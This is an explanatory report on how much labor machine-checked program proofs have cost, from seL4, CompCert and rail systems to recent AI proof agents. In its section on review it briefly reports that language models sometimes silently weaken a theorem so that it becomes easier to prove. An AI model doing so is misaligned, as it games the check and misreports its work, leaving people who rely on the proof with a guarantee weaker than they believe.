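# The labor cost of formal verification and how far AI has reduced it

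## What a machine-checked proof of a program is and how its labor is counted

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement, in logic, of what the program must or must not do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including those nobody thought to try, whereas testing compares the program's results with the expected ones for only some inputs. Researchers have verified an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware for all the others), a C compiler and a good deal of cryptographic software.

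Most software has no machine-checked proof, because until recently people had to write the proofs by hand, and even experts needed years for a few thousand lines of code. Language models now write them too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), a retrospective on twelve years of work in formal methods and a later move to software testing, dates the sudden improvement in AI proof writing to the models of late 2025. How much labor this saves depends on what the work involves, and a function of a few lines can illustrate most of that work.

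### A small function and its proof

The function below returns the largest number in a list. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and is modeled on Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file distributed with the language.

```
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
{
  m := s[0];
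  var n := 1;
  while n < |s|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |s|
    invariant m in s
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> s[k] <= m
  {
    if s[n] > m { m := s[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `|s|` is the length of the list and `s[0]` is its first element. The code takes the first element as the largest so far, then goes through the rest and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. The `requires` line is a precondition that the caller must supply a non-empty list. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the function returns. They require that the result occur in the list and that no element exceed it. Together they state functional correctness, meaning that the program does everything it is supposed to do. Dafny also proves some narrower properties that nobody has to write down, such as that the program never reads past the end of the list and that the loop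 eventually stops.

Both postconditions are necessary. Without `m in s`, a program could return any number bigger than everything in the list and still pass. Similarly, the official Dafny guide shows that if an absolute-value function is only required to return a non-negative result, a function that always returns 0 satisfies the requirement. Such gaps are easy to miss. The University of Maryland's lecture notes *Verification with Dafny* specify a function that should return two numbers in ascending order. The final version, which the notes describe as fully specified, requires that the first output is no larger than the second and that each output equals one of the inputs. A program that returns the second input twice meets these requirements, but for the inputs 1 and 2 it gives 2 as the minimum. The Debian file guards against this kind of mistake with a lemma (an intermediate statement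 proved on the way to the main theorem) showing that any two numbers that meet the postconditions must be equal. The same lemma for the Maryland function could not have been proved, which would have exposed the gap.

The three `invariant` lines are there only for the proof. A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier cannot check every pass individually. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and remains true after each pass. Dafny checks both conditions, which amounts to a proof by induction. When the loop ends, `n < |s|` is false, and since `n` is at most `|s|`, the two must be equal. Replacing `n` with `|s|` in the last invariant gives the last postcondition.

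Without that invariant, verification fails even though the program is still correct. A failed proof can mean that the code is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the solver needs another hint, and working out which is a large part of the job. The Dafny project's blog illustrates this with a square-root function that lacks a single invariant.

Excluding braces, this program has six lines of executable code, three of specification and three that support the proof. Larger programs need much more proof per line of code because their functions share data, and every operation that touches shared data must preserve the invariants about it. Twenty operations and ten invariants give up to 200 combinations to prove. Doubling both gives up to 800, while the code only doubles. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that for seL4, a small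 verified operating-system kernel, 80% of the effort in the longer of the two main proof stages went into establishing invariants.

### Two ways of writing the proof

In Dafny, Verus and F*, people annotate code and an SMT solver, a program that decides many logical formulas automatically, finishes the proof. The tool turns the code and its annotations into formulas, and the solver tries to prove each one. For the function above, this automates everything except the three invariants.

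But solvers are fragile. No procedure can settle every formula containing "for all", so solvers choose which instances to try using rules of thumb that depend on the formula's exact form. Renaming a variable or reordering assertions can break a proof that previously succeeded. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon Web Services whose proofs about authorization software became so brittle that they delayed deployments.

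The other way is to write the proof step by step in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dialogue in which the user supplies a step and the prover displays the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. To verify a program that finds the largest element of a list, a user might start with induction on the list. The prover then displays two goals. The first, for a list with a single element, is trivial. The second is for a list with one more element at the front, and the user may assume the claim for the shorter list. The user splits this goal into two cases, depending on whether the new element is larger than the old maximum, and proves each with a fact about the ordering of numbers.

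A proof assistant can handle almost any argument, however intricate, but somebody has to spell the argument out. It is also hard to know how much work is left. Donaldson describes how a minor lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which the user must then carry through every theorem that depends on it. In practice the two styles overlap, since proof assistants can pass routine goals to automatic provers. Both suit language models because an invariant or a proof step is hard to find but easy to check. A proof agent is a language model that writes proofs in a loop, using the checker's error messages to try again.

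### What the checker guarantees

A proof assistant reduces every proof to elementary logical steps that a small program checks, so it makes no difference whether an expert or a language model wrote the proof. This check guarantees that the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions. Dafny requires more trust, because its users rely on a solver and on the translation into formulas. A proof's trusted base is everything people must trust to rely on the proof. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, divides this base into formal models of components such as the processor, components that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proof. The specification also belongs in the base, because only a person can judge whether the theorem means what readers think it means.

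seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* shows what this comes to for a real system. The project assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as its model predicts, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory behind the processor's back. Its advice to anyone worried about the proof is to worry about these assumptions instead.

The checker itself has a good but imperfect record. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a checker. In July 2026, Lean's checker accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that its author had produced with AI assistance. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, an outdated version of an independent checker also accepted the file because of a second, unrelated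 bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent under close human supervision, so the main remaining risk for that checker is bugs in the compiler and runtime.

Extra checkers do not catch a wrong specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK, another language with a built-in verifier. While implementing SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the step that derives the encryption keys. The verifier still proved every proof obligation, because the specification did not fix the order of the fields. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, the standard implementation.

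### The tasks that make up a project

For the list function, the specification took three lines and Dafny supplied nearly everything else. For a real system, people first have to write a specification that may run to thousands of lines. They also need a mathematical model of the programming language or the machine, since a proof about C code is a proof about some formal definition of C. They build tools and libraries, such as lemmas about memory and arithmetic or commands that automate the project's most common proof steps. Then they look for the invariants, often by working out what a failed proof was missing, and write the proof itself.

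The next task is review, which requires someone to read the theorem but not the proof. This matters more when a model has done the writing. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher's account of working with proof agents, warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on Lean's acceptance of it.

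Maintenance lasts as long as the software does. When the code changes, some of the proof breaks, and the size of the change doesn't reliably predict how much. Klein and colleagues found that local optimizations took little effort to re-verify, but one change to less than 5% of seL4's code broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year. Critics argued as early as 1979 that real programs change too often for verification to be practical. Donaldson expects that argument to become much weaker if AI can keep proofs up to date with the code.

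### The units

A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. It includes all the work people did, even failed attempts, but it counts an expert's year the same as a beginner's. Many published figures are estimates made after the work was finished.

The proof-to-code ratio is the number of lines of proof divided by the number of lines of the program. Anyone with the files can compute it, but it doesn't measure how hard the lines were to write. It also depends on what is counted as proof. For the list function, the ratio is 0.5, or 1 if the specification is included. The ratio can also mislead in other ways that matter when comparing industrial projects.

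Dollars per line is the cost of the labor divided by the number of lines of program verified. It lets readers compare verification with ordinary software development, but it combines one-time and recurring costs. Klein and colleagues put seL4 at $362 a line, including the cost of writing the kernel, and estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would cost $127 a line because the tools would already exist.

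Proof goals are the individual statements that a project has to prove. They match the size of task a proof agent works on, but a count of them doesn't show how much they vary in difficulty or how many others people proved and later discarded. Xu and colleagues count about 70,000 goals in seL4's proof and about 140,000 over the project's history. Models with similar costs per goal can also differ widely in the cost of a finished project. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that requires agents to build whole verified code repositories, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting cost $1.21 per proved specification and $106 per fully verified repository, while Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.23 and $248.

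Tokens are the units of text in which providers measure and price the use of language models. Token counts measure the machine's work exactly, but they depend heavily on how the agent is built. On problems that both solved, Xu and colleagues' agent used 2.9 to 6.9 times fewer tokens than Amazon's. Token counts also leave out human time, which is the larger difficulty when comparing new projects with old ones. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. It gives the effort as 492 agent sessions, about 500,000 tool calls and under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented machines. None of these figures counts the researchers' own hours, which are needed for a comparison with person-years.

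### When a proof is worth its cost

Kleppmann writes that for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proof that would remove them, so developers skip the proof. That was usually the right decision when proofs took as much labor as seL4's, which required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code.

As a formula, verification pays when

*C* < *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + …

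where *C* is the cost of the proof, upkeep included, and each term on the right is the probability that a particular bug does harm multiplied by the damage. Only bugs that the specification rules out belong in the sum, and only those that cheaper methods such as testing would have missed.

Kleppmann adds that much of the damage falls on users, who do not decide whether to verify. Suppose a proof costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of expected damage, of which the developer would bear a fifth. The proof would prevent more damage than it costs, but the developer would spend $1 million to save $600,000. Cheaper proofs narrow that gap even if liability stays the same. Kleppmann also says AI makes proofs more valuable, because people who can rely on a proof no longer have to review AI-written code line by line.

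## What seL4 and CompCert cost to prove by hand

The figure of half a person-day per line comes from seL4. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished the seL4 proof in July 2009. Around the same time, Xavier Leroy at the French research institute INRIA led the development of CompCert, a verified C compiler. The two projects make a good baseline because people use the software and both teams published how much effort it took.

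Earlier attempts had gone badly. According to Klein and colleagues, a UCLA team spent five person-years in the late 1970s on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. To get that far, the team had to simplify the kernel so much that it ran about ten times slower.

### From the specification to the C code

seL4 is a microkernel, so device drivers, file systems and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. In 2009 it had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the 1,200 that start the machine up.

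The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification describes what each operation does, in terms of sets, lists and functions, and leaves open how.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a working prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle/HOL.
- The C code is the kernel that actually runs. Programmers wrote it by hand from the prototype, and another tool read it into Isabelle/HOL using a formal definition of C.

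The team's 2010 article *seL4* illustrates the layers with the scheduler, which decides what runs next on the processor. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it must search the queues in order of priority and let threads of equal priority take turns. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

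A lower layer refines a higher one if everything it can do is something the higher layer allows. To prove this, the team first defined which states correspond, for instance which arrangement of pointers in memory represents which tree in the specification. Write *R*(*a*, *c*) if the abstract state *a* corresponds to the concrete state *c*. The team then proved, for every kind of step, that

if *R*(*a*, *c*) holds and the concrete kernel can go from *c* to *c*′, then the specification allows a step from *a* to some *a*′ for which *R*(*a*′, *c*′) holds.

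Since both layers start in corresponding states, they still correspond after any number of steps. User programs may do anything to the memory they can access, so the theorem also covers buggy and malicious programs.

The team proved that the C code refines the abstract specification in two steps. The design proof showed that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the code proof showed that the C refines the executable specification. The design proof took about eight person-years and the code proof about three. The executable specification was already so close to C that the team had done most of the difficult reasoning before it reached the code. The team proved about 80 invariants on the executable specification and none on the C itself. For example, the scheduler's priority queues repeat information that each thread's state already contains, so the team had to prove that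 the two always agree.

These labor figures apply to code designed to be verified. The verified kernel runs on one processor core and keeps interrupts off most of the time, which removes most of the need to reason about concurrency. Its programmers also avoided some C features, including `goto`, calls through function pointers and pointers to local variables.

Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the code proof began in earnest. The team found another 144 during the proof. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The design proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which fixed bugs in the design or the algorithms.

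### What the different totals include

Published totals for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years. The best breakdown is in Klein and colleagues' 2014 paper. Toby Murray, who worked on seL4's security proofs, recommended it as the authoritative source in a 2015 post to the project's mailing list.

| Person-years | What they cover |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing, writing, documenting and testing the kernel: 2 for the Haskell prototype and 0.2 for the C |
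| 11 | The proofs about seL4 itself: 8 for the design proof and 3 for the code proof |
| 12 | An earlier estimate of the verification work specific to seL4 |
| 20.5 | The 11, plus 9 for reusable tools and libraries and 0.5 for the specifications |
| 22.7 | The 20.5, plus the 2.2 for the kernel |
| 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work and models that the final proof did not use |

The figures of 12 and 25 person-years appear in a 2010 paper by Klein, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. The 12 probably differs from the 11 only because of rounding and the half-year spent on specifications. Klein describes the 25 as the effort spent on verification, whereas *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, also includes the kernel's design and implementation in that figure. Depending on which is right, the exploratory and abandoned work took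 between two and five person-years. That range is approximate because the 2014 paper describes its figures for the original proof as rough, conservative estimates. The team counted hours week by week only for some of the later work.

The 20.5 person-year figure is the relevant comparison for a team that has to build its own tools, and the 11 person-year figure for one that can reuse existing tools. At 220 working days a year, 20.5 person-years is about 4,500 days, or half a day for each of the 8,700 lines, and 11 person-years is a little over a quarter of a day per line. Writing the kernel took about 480 days, or one day for every 18 lines, so the proof, at 4,500 days, took about nine times as long. The ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of C counts all 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including the libraries and some proofs that tools generated.

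The team expected a second kernel to take much less work. In 2009 it estimated that a repeat would take under 10 person-years, and it later estimated eight, with two for the kernel and six for the proof. Reusing the tools would not be enough to reach that figure, because the proof work specific to the kernel would also have to fall from 11 person-years to six. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, estimated in a comment under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) that the functional correctness proof for 64-bit Arm, which was already under way, still needed a few person-years of specialist time. The team had already verified that kernel on other processors, so six person-years for the proof of an entirely new one looks optimistic.

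### Dollars per line

Klein's 2010 paper put the cost of verification at $700 a line for all 25 person-years, under $350 for the 12 specific to the kernel, and about $230 for repeating the work. The 2014 figures were $362 for 22.7 person-years and $127 for a repeat. Most of this apparent drop comes from a lower labor rate. At 8,700 lines, the 2010 figures imply about $240,000 per person-year and the 2014 figures about $140,000. Person-years are therefore a safer basis for comparison with newer projects.

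Both papers compare their figures with about $1,000 a line, an industry rule of thumb for software at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. At that rate seL4 would have cost $8.7 million, while the 2014 figure comes to about $3.1 million. seL4 also has stronger evidence behind it, since even level 7, the highest, does not require a formal link between the design and the code. (The team's first paper, in 2009, gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 a line, which the 2014 paper corrects as an embarrassing typo.)

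*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, cites an estimate of about $1,000 a line that Green Hills, which makes another high-assurance kernel, had given about ten years earlier. The comparison with seL4 is rough because that estimate covers everything from design to evaluation and certification, whereas the seL4 figures exclude certification. Klein concedes that it is not entirely fair, but argues that verification is the most expensive part of certification and that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a specific security property.

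The 22.7 person-years spent on seL4 are roughly four to six times what a comparable unverified kernel takes. A standard cost model predicts four person-years for a conventionally developed kernel of its size, and Pistachio, an unverified kernel from the same family, took about six. If a repeat really took eight person-years, that would still be twice the model's prediction for a kernel with no proof.

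*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by seL4 researchers and General Dynamics, is the source of the range of $200 to $400 a line. General Dynamics was building products on a related kernel and planned to do the same with seL4. The upper end roughly matches what seL4 had cost, and the lower end is a forecast that a similar project would now cost half as much. The $362 covers all 22.7 person-years, although the white paper presents it as the price of the correctness proof alone and the 2016 blog post describes the team's figure of under $400 as leaving out one-off tools.

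The blog post also describes an attempt to reduce the labor without AI. The team designed Cogent, a restricted functional language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the Cogent program. People then only have to prove the Cogent program correct. Verifying two file system operations this way took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But the sample was only 500 lines, and a file system divides into independent parts more easily than a microkernel does. The team's Cogent file systems also used about twice as much processor time as hand-written ones.

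### What the team added after 2009

By 2014 the team had spent about 8.5 more person-years extending the proof. Roughly four went into security properties, two into the compiled code and two into a description of access rights that developers use to set up systems on seL4. The remaining five months went into an optimized path for passing messages between programs.

The security work shows how much labor a functional correctness proof can save later. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorization. Refinement preserves this property, so the team proved it for the abstract specification, and it then held for the C code too. The proof took 7.4 person-months, and the team estimates that proving it directly for the code would have taken about ten times as long.

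Proving confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn data without authorization, took 40.7 person-months. Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality, because if the specification allows several outcomes, the way the code chooses among them may leak a secret. The team therefore spent 18.5 of those person-months removing such choices from the specification and updating the correctness proof to match.

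The original proof also assumed that the C compiler, GCC, translated the kernel correctly. To remove that assumption, the team built a tool that uses SMT solvers to prove that the machine code GCC produced for seL4 behaves as the C code does. The team therefore did not need to verify GCC itself, which is much larger than the kernel.

The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014. Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, give a million, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives well over a million. The kernel still has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines, so there are about 100 lines of proof per line of code. Andronick (2019), in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*, points out that seL4 has several proofs, about different properties and about versions of the kernel for different processors. The higher ratio therefore does not mean that a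 line of C has become four times harder to prove. McInerney (2024), in *seL4 verification*, counted 18 verified configurations out of 32. Since then, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, has completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

### What changes to the kernel cost

Klein and colleagues report what several changes to the verified code cost:

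| Change | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week |
| New scheduler design | Small edits in almost every part that uses the scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Single-use permissions for replying to messages | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

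The changes that took the most work all involved invariants. The new scheduler needed an additional one, that every thread in the queue is ready to run, and the team had to prove that the whole kernel preserves it. The reply permissions took even more work. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under controlled conditions, but now it had to do so while passing a message. The team had to prove those conditions for many new code paths, and some of the conditions turned out to be false.

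Gerwin Klein wrote on the mailing list in 2015 that predicting these costs was "a bit of a black art", although the work was sustainable. Outsiders who wanted a verified feature that was not on the team's agenda had to fund it, so improvements often waited. In 2014 the verified version of the message path took 227 processor cycles, while the team's best unverified version took 188.

The longest wait was for support for mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones and the kernel limits how much time each may use. McInerney, who works at Proofcraft, explains that this support added only about 15% more code but affected existing invariants and required new ones. One new loop, for example, merges small allotments of processor time. To prove that it always ends, the team needed a new system-wide invariant that every time budget is at least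 twice the kernel's worst-case running time. In 2024 the proof was about halfway down the layers. The seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) that the functional correctness proof was complete for 64-bit RISC-V and still in progress for 64-bit Arm.

In return, the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, a common reason for changing ordinary software. Code outside the proofs still needs such fixes. The first seL4 release after July 2026 followed an audit of that code, and Anthropic had reported some of the problems.

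Klein and Kolanski describe how the team tried to reduce the work of repairing proofs. It separated the parts that depend on a particular processor from those that do not, wrote commands to automate common steps, and had a server recheck the proofs after every change. They wrote in 2021 that first steps had been taken toward having software repair broken proofs, but much remained to be done.

### CompCert

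A proof about C code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. The seL4 team checked the compiled kernel, and has to repeat that check for every new version. Leroy instead verified a compiler, CompCert, so one proof covers every program it compiles.

If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, the theorem guarantees that the assembly code behaves only in ways that the definition of C allows for the source program. For example, if someone has proved that the source never writes outside an array, the compiled program never does so either. CompCert may reject a program, and the theorem does not cover source code whose behavior C leaves undefined, such as code that divides by zero.

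CompCert also uses refinement, but in more and smaller steps. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes a version that translates a program from C to assembly in ten steps. One moves side effects out of expressions, another assigns variables to processor registers, and another lays out the memory for each function call. Each translation has its own proof that it preserves the program's behavior, and so do optimizations such as computing constants in advance. Together, these proofs cover the whole translation from C to assembly.

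That 2011 version took four person-years and 50,000 lines of Rocq. It covered more than the 2009 compiler, which Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes as translating Clight, a large subset of C, into PowerPC code. Secondary accounts give about 100,000 lines and six person-years for later versions, which support more of C and more processors.

CompCert's 50,000 lines include the compiler itself, which Leroy wrote in Rocq along with its proof, so the count is not directly comparable to seL4's 200,000. The pace of work was similar. At 220 working days a year, CompCert progressed at about 57 lines a day, and seL4, with 200,000 lines over 20.5 person-years, at about 44. CompCert took less work mainly because it needed fewer lines. A compiler is also better suited to proof than a kernel, because each translation takes one program and returns another, while the parts of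 a kernel all share the same data.

In the 2011 version of CompCert, the proof began after parsing and ended at assembly code, so users still had to trust the preprocessor, the parser, the assembler and the linker.

Independent testers have checked how reliable CompCert's verified part is. The developers of Csmith, a program that generates random C code to find compiler bugs, reported more than 325 bugs to the makers of various compilers. They used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. In early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find a case of wrong output code. It had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler.

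Qualifying CompCert for use in aircraft still took a lot of work, which the four person-years for the 2011 proof do not include. In March 2026 it qualified for use on a flight computer for the ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft, the first time anyone could claim credit toward certifying critical avionics software for having used a particular compiler. According to the CompCert project's website, the qualification was a "huge effort" by AbsInt, the company that carried it out, with guidance from Airbus.

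## Industrial verification and the search for what drives proof cost

The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run on formally verified software since October 1998, more than ten years before the seL4 team finished its proof. Its developers used the B method, writing a mathematical model of the software, refining it in steps until it was close to code, and proving each step correct. A tool then translated the result into Ada. In *Formal Methods*, Abrial, who invented the B method, compares Line 14 with a later B project, the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014) adds the Canarsie line of the New York subway.

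Microsoft Research later led two large projects that relied on SMT solvers. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues) verified two distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. One keeps copies of a service synchronized on different machines, and the other stores data across machines. Project Everest, a partnership with INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University that began in 2016, set out to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues published a retrospective, *Project Everest*, in June 2026. The project's largest body of hand-written verified code is HACL\*, a cryptographic library.

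In May 2026, Apple published proofs for part of corecrypto, the cryptographic library on its more than 2.5 billion active devices. The proofs cover ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

| Project | Property proved | Tool | Size | Published effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Métro Line 14 (1998) | Safety properties of train and door control | B method | 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 of Ada | 7.1 person-months of interactive proof |
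| Roissy airport shuttle (2007) | Safety properties of train control | B method | 183,000 lines of B, 158,000 of Ada | 4.6 person-months of interactive proof |
| New York Canarsie line (about 2006) | Safety properties of train control | B method | Over 86,000 lines of code on the trains alone | 55 person-months, 9 of them on proof |
| IronFleet (2015) | Both systems give only correct results and keep making progress | Dafny | | 3.7 person-years, including development of the method |
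| HACL\*, from Project Everest | Functional correctness and no basic timing leaks | F\* | 212,000 lines of F\*, 101,000 of C | |
| Apple corecrypto (2026) | Functional correctness of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Isabelle, SAW and Cryptol | Over 50,000 proof steps | |

The effort figures cover different things, so they can't be used to rank the projects. A blog summary of *IronFleet* (2015) gives the 3.7 person-years as a single total, and the blogger would have liked to know how long each system took once the method existed. Ahman and colleagues give no labor total for Everest. At the start, 25 researchers and engineers expressed interest in taking part, at different levels of involvement, and the team later grew. Apple writes only that formal verification takes "a tremendous investment of time and deep expertise".

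### Why the rail proofs took so little labor

*Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), a set of slides from Atelier B, describes how the Roissy project worked. The abstract model contains a set of occupied blocks, or stretches of track. One safety property requires the set to include every block where a detector registers a train. The concrete model replaces the set with an array that holds true or false for each block, and the developers have to prove that the array and the set always agree.

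Replacements like this one follow a pattern, so Siemens built tools that made most of them automatically. The tools wrote 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B, but the resulting code ran about 10% less efficiently. The prover proved 42,200 of the 43,600 statements (97%) automatically, and people guided it through the remaining 1,400.

Abrial's figures of 7.1 and 4.6 person-months cover only these interactive proofs, and he calculated them from the number of proofs by assuming that a person completes 15 a day. The real proof effort was probably much higher. Atelier B's breakdown of labor at Roissy implies that proof took about 27% of the total. If proof took only 4.6 person-months, the whole project would have taken 17, and each person would have produced more than 9,000 lines of finished Ada a month, which is hard to believe even with a tool writing most of the B. The 4.6 figure probably leaves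 out much of the work around the proofs, such as finding out why one failed and correcting the model.

Proof did not take the most labor on the Canarsie line or at Roissy. On the Canarsie line, four people spent seven months (28 person-months) turning the requirements into a formal model, while refinement, interactive proof and functional testing took nine person-months each. At Roissy, the abstract model took 55% of the labor, and less than a third of that went into proof. The seL4 team, in contrast, spent half a person-year on its specifications and 11 person-years on the proofs about the kernel.

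The design of the software explains much of this difference. On Line 14, the verified part of each subsystem runs as a single uninterruptible task that repeats every 350 milliseconds, so there is no concurrency to reason about. Atelier B recommends the process for procedural, logical software without floating-point arithmetic. The developers also used B only for the safety-critical third of the program, and they proved safety properties rather than everything the software should do. The proofs let them skip unit tests, and according to Abrial, the complete systems passed all their tests.

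### What SMT solvers save and what they cost

A solver shortens a proof by finding routine steps that the user of a proof assistant would otherwise have to write or call up. Building the whole Everest project sends about 66,000 queries to a solver, which settles some 622,000 proof obligations. The project's hand-maintained source is 1.3 million lines long. The implementation and proof of one algorithm that derives encryption keys together take about 100 lines.

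The savings were largest for cryptographic code, which mostly does arithmetic on a few arrays, and shrank when programs used many pointers. Low\*, the C-like part of F\* in which the team wrote much of its code, relied on the solver to work out which pieces of memory were separate. Once a program changed more than a few separate pieces, the solver often failed to finish in a reasonable time, and the user had to supply extra lemmas and assertions. One team member spent more than six months on a library for doubly linked lists, a data structure that programming students learn in their first year or two.

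Ahman and colleagues give a small example of what slows a solver down. A piece of assembly code copies register `rax` into register `rbx` and then adds `rax` to `rbx` twice, so `rbx` should end up holding three times `rax`. If the registers are two ordinary variables, a solver proves this at once. But Vale, Everest's language for assembly code, represented them as positions in a table. The solver then also had to establish that each position existed, that each instruction could use that register, and that writing to `rbx` left `rax` unchanged. It repeated much of this reasoning whenever it abandoned one line of search and tried another. On long stretches of code, the solving time grew very rapidly. To fix this, the team wrote a program that simplified the formulas before the solver received them.

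Users also have to repair brittle proofs like those that delayed Amazon's authorization software. The Everest team reduced this work by verifying generic versions of its algorithms, so that it had only one proof to repair when an unstable one broke. The hardest code required another form of manual proof work, in which programmers turned off parts of the solver's arithmetic, hid definitions from it and split functions into smaller pieces with their own specifications. After ten years, Ahman and colleagues still call the trade-off between automation and predictability an important research problem.

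Solvers also restrict which programs a team can write. The Everest team wrote its software from scratch in F\* because it believed code structured for proof would be easier to verify. Low\* could not express concurrency. The team built a successor that could, but moving the existing code to it would have taken too much labor, so HACL\* is still in Low\*. The team also never finished the proof for the handshake, the part of the protocol in which two computers agree on keys.

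To verify C and hand-optimized assembly that it was already developing, Apple divided the work between automatic and interactive tools. Engineers first translated the C by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. SAW, an automatic tool, then checked that the C matched the translation. Another tool converted the Cryptol into Isabelle, an interactive prover, where the engineers proved that it agreed with their formal version of the published standard. They proved only that each assembly routine did the same thing as the C routine it replaced, which was much easier than proving it against the standard. A substantial part of the effort went into libraries of reusable lemmas.

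The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could, in rare cases, have produced wrong output without any test detecting it. The proofs still assume that the compiler is correct, and they could not cover every message length for ML-DSA because of a limitation in SAW.

The choice of programming language can also remove some of the labor. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs about production code that developers wrote in Rust without adapting it for verification. Because Rust restricts how programs may share and change data, a translation tool can turn a function that modifies an array into one that returns a new array. This eliminates most of the reasoning about pointers that made the linked list so laborious to verify.

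### How far automation goes without language models

*Highly Automated Verification of Security Properties for Unmodified System Software* (Yang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Spoq2, one of the most automated tools for verifying existing C code. It verifies security properties, mainly that secret data cannot affect anything an outsider can observe.

Spoq2's main example is a function that takes a page of memory from a protected program and returns it to the rest of the system. The function has to erase the page before others can read it. Spoq2 models two copies of the system whose states differ only in their secrets, and uses the solver to check whether any single operation could make the visible parts differ. If no operation can, by induction no sequence of operations can.

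An operation with *n* paths through its code produces up to *n*² cases, because the two copies might take different paths. The example has four cases because it has two paths, one for a page that is already free and one for a page that is not. The path taken depends only on the page's status, which is not secret, so both copies must take the same one. Spoq2 therefore discards the two cases in which the paths differ, without calling the solver. Removing irrelevant cases and variables keeps the formulas small. With some of these steps switched off, some proofs had not finished after two days.

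Yang and colleagues verified four systems without changing their code. The table compares the number of lines people had to write with the number in earlier verifications of the same or similar software.

| System | Lines of code | Lines written by people for Spoq2 | Lines in the earlier verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's monitor for confidential virtual machines | 5,500 | 2,000 | 10,300 |
| Arm's trusted firmware | 10,000 | 1,600 | |
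| SeKVM, a Linux hypervisor | 4,000 | 1,300 | 5,800 |
| Komodo, a small security monitor | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,600 |

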